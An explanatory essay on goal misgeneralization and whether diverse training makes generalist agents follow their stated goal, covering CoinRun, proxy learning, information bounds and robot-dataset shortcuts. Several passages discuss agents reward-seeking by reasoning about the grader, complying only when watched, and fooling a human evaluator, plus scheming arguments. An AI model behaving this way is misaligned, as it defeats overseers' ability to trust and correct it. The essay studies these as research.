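# Does training on vast goal spaces make the goal input decisive in generalist agents?

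## Goals given as inputs, and what would make them decisive

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, usually a neural network, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings and acts, and a scoring rule chosen by its designers returns a number, the reward, which is high when things go as the designers wanted. Training then makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. In imitation learning, which needs no reward, people or other programs demonstrate the task and the network learns to reproduce what they did. Both methods produce a policy, a learned rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. The training distribution is the range of situations the agent meets while it learns and how often it meets each. Training can correct mistakes only in situations within that range.

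An agent that learns a single game doesn't need to be told its goal, but a generalist agent receives a goal along with each situation, as a formula, a code or a sentence. This goal input is called an instruction when it is in ordinary language. The goal space is the set of all goals that someone could state to the agent in training or testing. A goal-conditioned policy, written π(a | o, g), gives the probability of action a given observation o and goal g. A goal-blind policy, π(a | o), never receives g. It is a useful baseline because if it can pass a test, passing that test is no evidence that the goal input affected an agent's behavior.

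A network that takes the goal g as an input can learn to ignore it and still count as goal-conditioned under this notation. Google DeepMind trained its XLand agents on an enormous variety of generated goals, and its SIMA agents take instructions in video games. Whether such training makes the stated goal determine what an agent does is a separate question from whether the agent scores well.

In a simple example, a room contains a purple sphere and a yellow cube, and an instruction tells the agent which one to fetch. After successful training, someone changes the room slightly and asks for the sphere, but the agent doesn't bring it. The agent may have got stuck against a wall, or it may have crossed the room without trouble and brought back the cube.

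### Failing competently

The agent that brings back the cube is a case of goal misgeneralization. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) use the term for cases where an agent gets low reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward from the intended one. In CoinRun, for instance, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, and their agents learned to run to the end of the level. The end of the level was a proxy, something that coincides with the intended goal in training but may not do so later.

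Their criterion for "appears to optimize" compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what the agent did. Here p_agt(τ) is the probability of τ if it came from something pursuing a reward function, averaged over many candidate reward functions, and p_dev(τ) is the probability of τ if it came from an arbitrary rule with no aim, averaged over such rules. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if test reward is low while p_agt(τ) is on average greater than p_dev(τ).

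Langosco and colleagues computed this for a small grid. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy was goal-directed if it found the goal wherever it was, and the same probability for a policy that reliably went to the square where the goal used to be. It gave a probability of 0.07 for a policy that had memorized one route and wandered when its starting point changed. In large environments the sums become intractable, and a sensible prior over reward functions is hard to specify.

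A check that takes less work is to compare a policy's performance on two kinds of levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) separates levels where the intended goal and the proxy require different actions, which are distinguishing cases, from levels where they agree. If a policy does well where the two goals agree and scores well on the proxy where they differ, then inability is a poor explanation for its low reward on the intended goal.

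*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the agent must be capable of the intended goal in the new setting. A model counts as capable of a task if it would need only a little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning from scratch. Suppose the sphere in the changed room is too slippery for the agent's gripper, and the agent brings the cube. Its low reward and goal-directed behaviour meet Langosco and colleagues' definition, but Shah and colleagues classify this as a failure of capability. Shah and colleagues' definition also covers learning without any reward, which matters for robots that learn by imitation.

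The main example from Shah and colleagues also uses coloured spheres. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit several of them in an order it did not know. In training, it was accompanied by a scripted bot that visited them in the correct order, and it learned to follow the bot. When Shah and colleagues substituted a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe the reward. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which hurt its score less because doing nothing scores around zero.

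### Three senses of "decisive"

The weakest requirement for a goal input is that changing it changes the agent's behaviour. The direct test is to keep the room fixed and change the instruction from "fetch the purple sphere" to "fetch the yellow cube". If the agent heads the same way both times, then the policy π(a | o, g) is in effect π(a | o), at least for that room.

Removing the instruction altogether tests the same thing, but the result is harder to interpret. If the agent does just as well without an instruction, the scene alone was enough, and its earlier successes are little evidence that it used the words. If it does worse, the goal input probably contributed something. But blank instructions may not have appeared in training, and that could account for part of the drop.

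An agent can pass the swap test in an ordinary room and still follow the scene instead of the goal when the two conflict. Suppose that in training, rooms with a blue carpet nearly always came with a request for the sphere, and someone now asks for the cube in such a room. An agent that fetches the sphere anyway is using a scene shortcut, which means it does the task that went with the scene in training, regardless of the instruction. The goal is decisive in a stronger sense if it determines what the agent does even when the scene or past frequency suggests another task. The test is again to change the goal in a fixed scene, but the scene has to be one that usually came with a different goal in training. A swap in a room that came equally often with both requests would not reveal the shortcut.

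An agent's pull towards some goals need not come from how often they appeared in training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach particular coloured shapes in mazes, then put them in mazes with two objects, often including ones they had never been trained to seek. The agents received no goal input, yet their choices were consistent enough that a single score per object predicted most of them. An instruction may therefore have to override a preference that nobody intended.

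An agent can also respond to the goal without following what it means. Suppose the sphere was always on the left in training and the cube on the right. The agent could learn that "purple sphere" means "go left and grab". It would pass every swap test in the original room, with or without the carpet, because each instruction does produce its own movement. This is an instruction shortcut, in which the agent uses the words to recall a trained movement or place and never looks for the object they name. Moving the sphere to the right while keeping the instruction the same exposes the shortcut if the agent still goes left.

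New combinations test meaning in a similar way. In the original room everything purple is a sphere, so an agent could treat the word "sphere" as a name for purple things. A room with a purple cube and a yellow sphere would show which meaning it had learned. Langosco and colleagues ran a version of this test without instructions. Agents that had learned to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced the result and traced it to the colour channel of the image through which the agent had learned to detect its target, a detail a designer would be unlikely to specify. It is debatable whether those agents were wrong, because training had never settled whether the goal was yellow things or lines. Langosco and colleagues call the result misgeneralization only on the assumption that the agent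 is meant to collect lines. A goal input can make clear which goal the person giving the instruction intends, but it settles the question for the agent only if the agent learned the words the way that person uses them.

A goal input can be decisive in some of these senses but not others. An agent might know what a sphere is, find one anywhere in a plain room, and still bring the wrong object whenever the carpet is blue. A fully decisive goal input would have to be decisive in all three senses, and each is a matter of degree. One agent may follow the carpet instead of the goal only if 99 in 100 blue-carpet rooms in training asked for the sphere, while another may do so if only 80 in 100 did.

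### Many goals or many worlds

Training draws pairs of a world w and a goal g from a joint distribution p(w, g). "Diverse training" can therefore mean training on varied worlds (different layouts, obstacles, lighting or object positions) or on varied goals.

Training in varied worlds mostly makes an agent more competent. An agent that is asked for the purple sphere in each of ten thousand rooms learns to get around rooms, but it has no reason to learn to read the instruction, which never changes. Langosco and colleagues even list a varied training environment among the preconditions of goal misgeneralization, since without it an agent tends to memorize action sequences and break down in new environments. Their own agents trained on varied, procedurally generated levels and still learned proxies. To prevent that, they write, "diversity of a different sort is needed", namely levels in which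 pursuing the proxy does not achieve the intended goal.

A long list of goals does not by itself make the goal input decisive. Suppose there are ten thousand instructions, and each occurs only in its own room. Then g is a function of w, and a goal-blind policy that recognizes the room can match any score that a goal-conditioned policy achieves. The effect of goal variety depends on how goals and worlds are combined, specifically whether the same room appears with different instructions and the same instruction appears in rooms where the object has moved.

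The coloured spheres show how easily this goes wrong. The correct order was random in every episode, so the goal varied, but the agent did not receive the order as an input. It had to infer the order, and the bot's path was a reliable guide in every training episode that had a bot.

### Two positions on what diversity does

One view is that goal diversity removes the spurious correlations behind goal misgeneralization. A proxy survives training only if it keeps predicting reward, and each new goal or situation is another chance for it to fail. Langosco and colleagues argue that a more diverse training distribution lets the agent learn to distinguish the reward from its proxies. Shah and colleagues list more diverse data first among their general mitigations and report a case where it worked. In a grid game with apples, monsters and protective shields, agents trained on 25-step episodes kept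 collecting shields after the monsters were gone, but agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, did not.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, accept that training on a wider range of tasks would reduce many such correlations. They also offer a reason to hope that following instructions could become a general goal. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a language model tuned to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French. They take this as a sign that the model had learned some representation of obedience that held across languages.

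The opposing view is that diversity moves the correlations to features that are harder to notice. Ngo and colleagues also give an argument for this view. Some behaviors, such as acquiring resources, help with nearly every task, so training on more tasks would reinforce them more consistently. Shah and colleagues worry about features that stay fixed throughout training because nobody thought to vary them, such as the absence of a pandemic.

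Kirk and Krueger (2022), in *Causal Confusion as an Argument Against the Scaling Hypothesis*, argue that a model can fail even with unlimited diverse data if a cause goes unobserved. In their example, someone in shorts buys ice cream with probability 90% when it is sunny and 25% when it is not. A model given data on the shorts but not the weather can only learn an average. If half its data come from sunny days, that average is 57.5%, which is wrong in both sunny and cloudy towns. Adding data from more towns only shifts the average. One commenter objected that a deep network could infer the hidden variable from other clues. The reply was that, without labels or the chance to intervene, the network could not identify which of its guesses was right. The argument concerns models that learn from a fixed dataset, and Kirk and Krueger leave open whether it also applies to agents that learn by acting.

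Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, come closest to the case of a stated goal. They used a simple environment where the input could specify some goals but not others, and found that agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals. They tried to explain which goals the agents pursued by subtle features of the environment, which in effect acted as a second, implicit goal input.

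A more recent version concerns reward-seeking, or acting on what the agent expects to be scored well, even when that departs from the request. The essay *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to suggest that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. Training reinforces a trick that works in one environment only there and in similar environments, but it can reinforce a habit of reasoning about the grader in all of them. The result assumes that this habit gives an advantage on average and carries over between environments at least as well as ordinary skills do. The essay describes its assumptions as strong and unrealistic, and offers the result as a hypothesis.

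Two of these groups supply arguments to both sides, and both sides accept that varied training breaks some proxies. They disagree about what remains, and the difference would show up in the room with the sphere and the cube. If diversity removes the correlations, an agent trained on enough goals should fetch the right object even when the room changes in a way its designers never considered. If diversity moves the correlations to features that were the same in every training room, the agent will handle new carpets, positions and colours but go wrong when one of those features changes.

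## What training on many goals can and cannot force, in theory

### The ceiling on guessing

Suppose an agent in the room is told to fetch the purple sphere in half its training episodes and the yellow cube in the other half, and has time to fetch only one object per episode. An agent that never reads the instruction will fail half the time, whichever object it fetches. With ten objects, each requested equally often, it will fail nine times out of ten.

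The basic argument that training on diverse goals makes an agent use the goal input can be stated exactly. Let k goals be equally likely in a scene, and let q_i be the probability that a goal-blind policy achieves goal i there. If the goals are mutually exclusive, at most one is achieved in any episode, so the q_i add up to at most 1. The policy's success rate is their average, which is at most 1/k. A policy that reads the goal can in principle succeed every time, so training can raise the success rate by up to 1 − 1/k above that bound by making the agent use the goal input.

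When some goals are more common than others, a policy that ignores the goal input does best by always attempting the most common goal. If the instruction is to fetch the sphere in 99% of rooms with blue carpet, an agent that always fetches the sphere in those rooms succeeds 99% of the time, and reading the instruction adds one percentage point. If the instruction is to fetch the sphere in only 80% of those rooms, reading it adds 20 points.

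Robot policies come close to this arithmetic. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, trained a small policy with and without instructions on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks for a robot arm. One group of ten LIBERO tasks shares a single scene and a single set of objects, as the task files examined in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) confirm. On those ten tasks the policy with instructions succeeded 95.8% of the time. The policy without them managed 9.2%, just under the ceiling of 10%. Chen and colleagues explain the result with the formula

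p(a | o) = Σ_g p(a | o, g) p(g | o).

Without the goal, the policy can only learn the mixture of what demonstrators did for every goal that occurs in the scene, and in effect it picks one at random. In RoboTwin 2.0, a set of fifty two-armed tasks, the scene identifies the task, and removing the instruction raised success slightly, from 75.8% to 78.5%. Each version was trained only once, so a gap that small could be noise, but the instruction was clearly not needed.

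The ceiling is higher when an agent has time to try several goals in turn. If one episode can satisfy up to m of the k goals, the q_i can add up to m, and the ceiling becomes m/k. Suppose an agent needs one minute to fetch an object, in a room with ten of them, and the scoring rule only checks whether the right object ever arrived. In five minutes, the agent can bring five objects and pass half the time while ignoring the instruction. In ten minutes, it can bring all ten and pass every time. Goals can also overlap, so that an agent satisfies more than one without extra time, as when it may be told to stand near the sphere or near the cube and stands between them.

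An agent that observes its reward can do better than guess blindly, even if it ignores the goal. If reward arrives for as long as the right object is in place, the agent can try the objects one by one and leave the rewarded one there. It loses only search time, since with k objects it needs (k + 1)/2 attempts on average instead of one. Designers can restore the incentive to read the goal by keeping episodes short or by counting only the first object the agent brings.

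Success above the ceiling proves that the goal input affects behaviour in that scene, which is the weakest sense of "decisive". A policy that uses an instruction shortcut, mapping the words straight to a place, also exceeds the ceiling as long as each object stays in its usual place. If the objects are moved so that the named one is equally likely to be in any of m places, that policy succeeds at most 1/m of the time.

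### How much of the goal the scene gives away

Information theory gives a more general version, which also covers goals that are not equally likely. The entropy H(g) measures uncertainty about the goal in bits: one bit for a fair coin toss, three bits for a fair choice among eight. H(g | w) is the average uncertainty that remains once someone has seen the scene w. The conditional mutual information I(g; a | w) is how much further that uncertainty falls when the observer also sees what the agent does, a. So

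I(g; a | w) = H(g | w) − H(g | a, w) ≤ H(g | w),

and the inequality holds because an entropy is never negative. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, use this bound to explain why robot policies so often ignore their instructions.

The bound H(g | w) depends on how varied the goals are within each scene, not on the total number of goals. With eight equally likely goals in every scene, H(g | w) is log₂ 8, or 3 bits, so an agent's actions can carry up to 3 bits about its goal. With a billion goals but only one per scene, H(g | w) is zero, because the scene already supplies the roughly 30 bits needed to identify the goal. With two equally likely goals in each of a hundred rooms, H(g | w) is 1 bit.

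The blue-carpet rooms fall in between. If the goal is the sphere in 80 of 100 such rooms and the cube in the rest, H(g | w) is 0.72 bits, and at 99 of 100 it is 0.08 bits. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* found that another group of ten LIBERO tasks uses nine scenes, eight with one task each and one with two. If the ten tasks are equally frequent, the scenes leave an average of only 0.2 bits of uncertainty about the goal, and a goal-blind policy could succeed 90% of the time.

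H(g | w) is an average over rooms, so it can be high even if some rooms don't require the agent to read the goal. If nine rooms in ten come with eight equally likely goals and the tenth always comes with the same goal, H(g | w) is 2.7 bits, but the agent doesn't need to read the goal in the tenth room. It may well do so anyway, because a habit of reading the goal that works in nine rooms also works in the tenth. The bound covers only how much use of the goal the training data can contain, so it cannot be used to predict whether the habit will spread from one room to another.

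Success rates also set a lower limit on how much the goal affects behaviour. If an agent usually succeeds among many equally likely, mutually exclusive goals, an observer can usually name the goal from what the agent did. Fano's inequality, from information theory, converts the success rate into bits. For the ten tasks that share one scene, 95.8% success means that the robot's behaviour carried at least 2.9 of the 3.3 bits needed to identify the goal. Training can therefore force the goal to have a large effect on behaviour within a scene, because a high score on varied goals there is impossible otherwise.

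Lian and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the case of zero bits, where the scene determines the instruction. They write that a model then cannot learn to make its actions depend on the instruction beyond what the scene already supplies. This goes a little too far. If every scene has one instruction and every instruction has one scene, the words identify the task as well as the picture does, and a policy that read only the words would fit the data equally well. Training then gives the agent no reason to prefer the words to the picture, but the agent could still learn to rely on the words.

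### Pooling data from separate sources

Large robot datasets rarely come from one place. Several laboratories each record their own tasks with their own cameras, and someone then pools the recordings. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, analysed what this does to the link between goals and scenes. They call the features that should affect the action u, such as the instruction and the object's position, and the features that should not affect it v, such as the camera angle. Within each source, they assume, u and v are independent. They then pool two sources in equal shares and measure the link with the normalised mutual information

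Ī(u, v) = 2I(u; v) / (H(u) + H(v)),

which runs from 0 for no link to 1 when each variable determines the other.

Their first proposition covers sources with disjoint supports, meaning that no value of u or v occurs in both. In that case Ī = 4/(C + 4), where C is the sum of the four entropies within the sources, H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂). The camera angle identifies the source of an episode, but gives no other information about u because u and v are independent within each source. Since the two sources are equally likely, I(u; v) is 1 bit. Pooling also adds the bit that identifies the source to the entropy of each variable, so H(u) + H(v) = C/2 + 2. Substituting gives 2/(C/2 + 2), which is 4/(C + 4).

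Suppose each variable has the same number of equally likely values in each source, and let u be the goal and v the scene:

| Values per variable in each source | C | Normalised mutual information | Mutual information | Goal uncertainty left by the scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 8 | 12 | 1/4 | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| 1,024 | 40 | 1/11 | 1 bit | 10 bits |

The normalised figure falls from 1 to 1/11 only because the denominator grows, while the link stays at one bit. For example, an agent might be trained in two laboratories, one with a camera on the left and eight kinds of fruit, the other with a camera on the right and eight kinds of tool. The agent needs three bits from the instruction to pick the right object, but it can take the fourth bit, whether to look for a fruit or a tool, from the camera position. This shortcut is as reliable with a thousand kinds of fruit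 as with one. If someone puts a hammer among the fruit and asks for it with the camera on the left, the agent may well bring a fruit instead.

So variety within sources weakens the shortcut without removing it. This still helps, because training now pushes the agent to get 3 or 10 bits from the instruction rather than none, and a network that uses most of an instruction may more easily learn to use the rest. But training on this data never penalizes an agent for getting the last bit from the camera instead.

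Overlap between the sources can remove it. Xing and colleagues' second proposition adds up, over every value that occurs in both sources, its probability in the first source and its probability in the second. The sum S is 0 when the sources share nothing and 4 when they share every value of both variables, and the proposition states that

Ī ≤ (4 − S) / (C + 4 − S).

If each variable has eight values, C is 12, and the limit falls from 1/4 at S = 0 to 1/7 at S = 2 and zero at S = 4.

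This result needs a condition that Xing and colleagues leave out. Each shared value must be equally common in both sources, or some terms in the proof don't cancel. Suppose two laboratories both use the same two cameras and request the same two objects, a sphere and a cube. In the first, 90% of requests are for the sphere and 90% of episodes use the left camera. In the second, both figures are 10%. The sources overlap completely, so the formula gives zero. Yet in the pooled data, 82% of left-camera episodes have a request for the sphere, and the mutual information between camera and request is about 0.32 bits. Sharing goals across sources therefore isn't enough to remove this correlation if the goals and cameras are used at different rates in each source.

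Matching the frequency of each request across sources is enough. The camera angle then carries no information about the request, even if each laboratory uses an angle that no other laboratory does. This is more practical than making the sources overlap in every respect, because recording the same list of tasks in each place is easier than moving a camera or rebuilding a room.

Existing data fall far short of this. Xing and colleagues examined a widely used selection from Open X-Embodiment, a pooled collection of robot recordings, and counted 165 overlapping tasks among 182,158. Most of its sources contained fewer than ten tasks. The assumption of independence within a source can also fail. When they raised the number of camera positions in a simulation from two to ten by giving each task its own, one policy's success on unfamiliar pairings of task and camera position fell to zero. The added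 positions made the views more varied, but they also made it possible to identify the task from the camera position alone.

The propositions measure how available a shortcut is, but a network may not use it. Xing and colleagues suspect that a network will use the shortcut when the irrelevant feature differs more sharply between sources than the relevant one, which depends on what networks can easily learn.

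### What a training set leaves open

Everything so far concerns correlations that someone could in principle measure in the training data and remove. The opposing argument starts from those that remain:

1. Any training set leaves some features constant, or tied to particular goals.
2. Two policies that differ only in how they respond to those features get the same score in training.
3. So something other than the score determines which of them the agent learns, and it need not be the one that follows the goal.

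Suppose the lamp in the training room was always on. One policy fetches whatever object the instruction names. Another does so only when the lamp is on, and fetches a different object when it is off. In training, both beat the 1/k ceiling by the same margin, and with eight objects to choose from, the behavior of each carries the same 3 bits of information about the instruction. Adding a billion goals would not separate the two policies if the lamp stayed on in every episode, but a few episodes with the lamp off would.

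Every training set almost certainly leaves something constant. A designer can vary a detail such as a lamp after thinking of it, but the list of things a network could detect has no obvious end. *Norms at a Price* (2026) treats the classic cases of goal misgeneralization as problems of sparse coverage, which more varied data and goals can fix. It argues that they can't separate a policy that complies with a norm from one that complies only when someone is watching. Someone has to score an episode before it can be used for training, and scoring it makes it a watched episode, so more data only adds watched episodes. The paper also argues that coverage gets worse for agents that act over long periods, since the number of possible sequences of events grows combinatorially with length.

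A policy can behave differently when unwatched only if something in its input differs between the two conditions. The second policy in this example would therefore behave the same way in use as in scoring if the episodes looked exactly alike. But whoever runs the agent would have to make sure that nothing in the input reveals whether an episode is scored.

The two policies get the same score almost by definition, since a score computed from behaviour in training can't depend on behaviour elsewhere. *Norms at a Price* goes further and states that every update computed from such data is also the same for both. This needs a qualification for neural networks, because the update also depends on the network's weights, and two networks with different weights can behave identically on the training data. They may then diverge as training continues, so training can end up favouring one of the two policies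 even though both get the same score.

People disagree about the step to a conclusion about goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a lemma that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may produce goal misgeneralization, though the lemma doesn't give a probability. Its example is an agent trained with labels that are always correct. The agent could learn to predict correct labels or to predict the labels that a human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, but they differ on computer code written to fool the engineer.

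We can't work out how likely an agent is to follow its goal in the dark by counting the policies that fit its training. With the lamp off, an agent with eight possible instructions and eight objects has 8⁸ ways to respond, or about 16.8 million, and only one of them brings the right object every time. If all of these were equally likely, the chance of the agent following the goal would be one in 16.8 million. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay against a similar argument that training will probably produce scheming AI systems, points out that the same reasoning would show that neural networks always memorize their training data and never generalize, since far more functions fit the data and fail elsewhere than fit the data and succeed elsewhere. Networks do generalize, so training doesn't pick at random from the policies that fit.

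That reply is convincing against the count, but something other than the score still determines what training produces, as the argument concluded. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper, argues that the training data shape the structures that form inside a network, and that these structures determine how the network generalizes. According to the paper, anyone who hopes to align AI systems through their data needs to understand both steps. On this view, whether diverse goals make the goal input decisive depends on what networks tend to learn, which needs to be tested with experiments.

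If a program generates goals and rooms at random and holds some back, the held-back ones come from the same distribution as the rest, so ordinary statistics can measure how well an agent generalizes to them. An agent that passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure has, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 0.1% on that distribution. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) uses this idea to build a framework that breaks an overall intention into many specific requirements. It shows how much independent evaluation is needed to give rigorous evidence across the requirements that the collection represents. It leaves open when learning will extend to kinds of requirements the system has never met, and whether the chosen requirements capture the intention at all. The lamp example falls under these open questions because the lamp would have been on in all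 3,000 tests.

### Whether the leftover features do any harm

Several readers of Kirk and Krueger's essay on causal confusion replied that an agent's behaviour might depend on leftover features without any effect on which goal it pursues. One reader's examples of hidden variables in language models' training data were the web address a text was taken from and the memory limit of the computer a program was written for. A model confused about these would make worse predictions, but the reader saw no reason why it should be dangerous.

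The same comment argued that scale should help because larger models compress their data better, and fewer strategies can achieve better compression. Using the true causal structure remains one of those strategies, while relying on shallow patterns such as spurious correlations does not.

This is a good argument in the case of the lamp. "Fetch what the instruction names" is a shorter rule than "fetch what the instruction names if the lamp is on, and otherwise fetch something else", so a learner with any preference for short rules will learn the first. For any feature that was constant in training, the same preference favors a rule that follows the goal regardless of that feature.

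The argument from simplicity is less clear for features that were tied to goals. If each camera angle always came with one task, "do the task that goes with this angle" could be a simpler rule than one that requires parsing a sentence and finding the object it names. A preference for simple rules would then favour the shortcut. Behaviour can also depend on a feature that stayed constant in training, without any extra clause in the rule. For example, an agent trained in lamplight might recognise purple by a signal in the image that happens to work in that light. Its rule would be as short as possible and still fail in the dark. The agents in the colour and shape experiments similarly detected their target through one colour channel.

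When an agent can no longer recognise its target, whether it fails harmlessly depends on what else it can do. If it learned only one task, it will probably wander around. An agent trained on a thousand goals can do a thousand things well, so if the dark room makes it mistake the cube for the sphere, it will cross the floor efficiently and bring the cube. Goal diversity may therefore make some failures more like goal misgeneralization, because it gives the agent the skill to pursue a wrong goal. The reader's examples came from models that predict text, where a wrong variable mostly reduces accuracy, so they don't carry over easily to these agents.

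Another reason not to worry is that the problem could be repaired. One reader cited work suggesting that trained networks often already contain the right features but fail to use them, so retraining only the last layer is enough. Another asked why further training in the new setting wouldn't clear up the confusion. Kirk and Krueger answered that if the further training is of the same kind, the model may just learn the new setting's spurious correlations, which would keep its scores high until the next change. Leftover features are easy to fix once identified, but both repairs require someone to notice the problem first, and the opposing argument is about features that nobody has identified.

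### What competence on many goals implies

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that is competent over a wide enough class of goals must contain an accurate model of its environment. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, which the agent fully observes, and that taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. Goals are formulas about what should happen over time, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", and can include alternatives joined by "or". The depth n of a goal is the number of steps it has to achieve in order. An agent is competent if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible.

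Under these assumptions, someone who can only query the agent's policy can compute an estimate of P whose error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

When the probability P is 1/2 and the agent has no avoidable failures, the error is at most 0.1 at depth 51 and 0.01 at depth 5,001. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, the bound at depth 51 rises to 0.14.

The proof recovers the estimate from the agent's choices. Suppose a lever lights a lamp with probability P = 30%, and the agent must pull it ten times. Its goal is for the lamp to light either at most r times or more than r times. A perfect agent pursues whichever option is more likely, and its actions show which one that is. For r = 2 it pursues "more than 2", and for r = 3 it switches to "at most 3". The switching point is the median number of successes, which is P(n + 1) rounded down, where n is the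 number of pulls. A switch at 3 therefore puts P between 3/11 and 4/11, or 27% and 36%. With more pulls, the range narrows.

This procedure works only if the agent's actions change with the goal. A goal-blind policy would act the same way for every r and reveal nothing. The definition of competence already excludes such policies, because the goals include "take action a now" and "take action b now". A deterministic policy that ignores its goal takes at most one of these actions and fails the other goal completely, although an ideal agent would achieve both. Its δ is therefore 1, which makes the error bound infinite. So the theorem assumes that the goal input is decisive, at least within one environment, and derives a world model from that assumption. It doesn't show that training on many goals makes the input decisive.

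The assumption is less demanding than it seems in some respects. The proof requires competence on only a small set of n either-or goals for each probability, so competence on a modest range of tasks could be enough to require a model that in principle supports any task. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the probabilities with a small average error even from trained agents that failed some goals completely, which violates the definition. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, and to less general agents. However, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal it must achieve on its next move while its policy reveals nothing useful about the probabilities.

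A world model does not determine which goal an agent will pursue. An agent with an excellent model of a room can bring a cube as efficiently as a sphere. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes the model, and make no claim about how the agent uses it.

They also find that generalizing to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than generalizing to new goals. Suppose a lamp and a buzzer in a room always come on together. An agent can plan perfectly for every goal in that room without knowing whether the lamp sets off the buzzer or the reverse, because the probabilities are the same either way. If someone then cuts the wire between them, the agent needs to know which sets off the other. Training on more goals in the original room can't teach it this, because each goal has the same optimal policy under both wirings.

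## Experiments on how often training must separate a goal from its proxy

If training never separates a goal from its proxy, an agent can score equally well by pursuing either. An agent that pursues the proxy keeps failing if every episode separates them. Researchers have trained agents at many rates between these extremes, with the goal and proxy separated in as few as one in 100,000 training levels and as many as one in five.

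### CoinRun

CoinRun is a two-dimensional platform game. The agent starts at the left edge of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for touching a coin, which ends the episode. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps. Terrain and enemies differed from level to level, but the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall.

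Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random reachable places, in levels the agent had never seen. The agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It collected some coins by bumping into them on the way. In the final version of the paper, they report that this behaviour was consistent across ten training runs.

The agent could have learned to move right or to go to the wall, and either proxy would explain this behaviour. To find out which it had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, so "move right" is the better description. The network also had a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward and guides training but doesn't choose actions. Its estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible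 difference to it. One network had therefore learned two proxies, and a designer who guessed one could easily have missed the other. Placing the coin at random happens to separate it from both proxies.

The dose experiment trained new agents with the coin placed randomly in a fixed share of levels. The 2021 version used shares of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10%, and the final version went up to 20%. A run counted as goal misgeneralization if the agent missed the coin and reached the end, and as a capability failure if it died or got stuck. Randomly placing the coin in 2% of levels cut goal misgeneralization to roughly a third of its rate at 0%, and higher shares cut it further.

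An agent that ignores coins will still hit some of them, so Langosco and colleagues also measured how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. Even the agents trained with every coin at the end of the level missed fewer coins than they would have if the coins were invisible, which suggests that the coin had a little influence on them. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different network and learning algorithm, and found almost no such influence. Their agent scored nearly the same whether the coin was visible or not. In their videos, it runs past the coin to the end, and the episode times out with no reward.

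Shah and colleagues varied the range of coin positions instead of the share of levels that separated the goal from its proxy. An agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. Most of its training levels separated the goal from its proxy, but the coin was never far from its usual place.

Training on a narrow range of goal positions worked less well in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner. They varied the size of the region from 1 to 16. As the region grew, agents got better at finding cheese placed at random in the maze, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Even a region two squares wide and two squares high has three squares off the corner, so agents trained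 on it saw many cases where the cheese was not in the corner.

A likely explanation is that a slightly broader proxy, "go to the upper right and look around there", still earned full reward in training. The CoinRun agents could have learned an equivalent rule, to run to the last fifth of the level and then look for the coin, but they didn't. So whether agents learn the goal depends both on the share of training cases that distinguish it from the proxy and on how far those cases depart from the usual ones. The distance needed varies from game to game.

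### Keys and chests

In the keys-and-chests game, an agent walks through a maze, picks up keys and uses one key to open each chest. Only opening a chest earns reward. Koch and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

In the test mazes, half the keys were useless, but the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chests. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen.

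The proxy is less clear-cut here than in CoinRun, because an agent that only collected keys would earn nothing in training. The agent had learned to open chests, but also to value keys for their own sake. When keys are scarce, each one can open a chest, so valuing every key loses the agent almost no reward. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned this proxy partly because keys give more frequent feedback than chests do. Correcting it would have required training mazes with surplus keys.

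### Why 1% can be too little

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* offers an explanation of why a small dose can fail, and tests a way to raise the dose automatically. Let V(π; θ) be the average reward, between 0 and 1, that policy π earns in level θ. The regret of π in that level is how far it falls short of the best possible policy there:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

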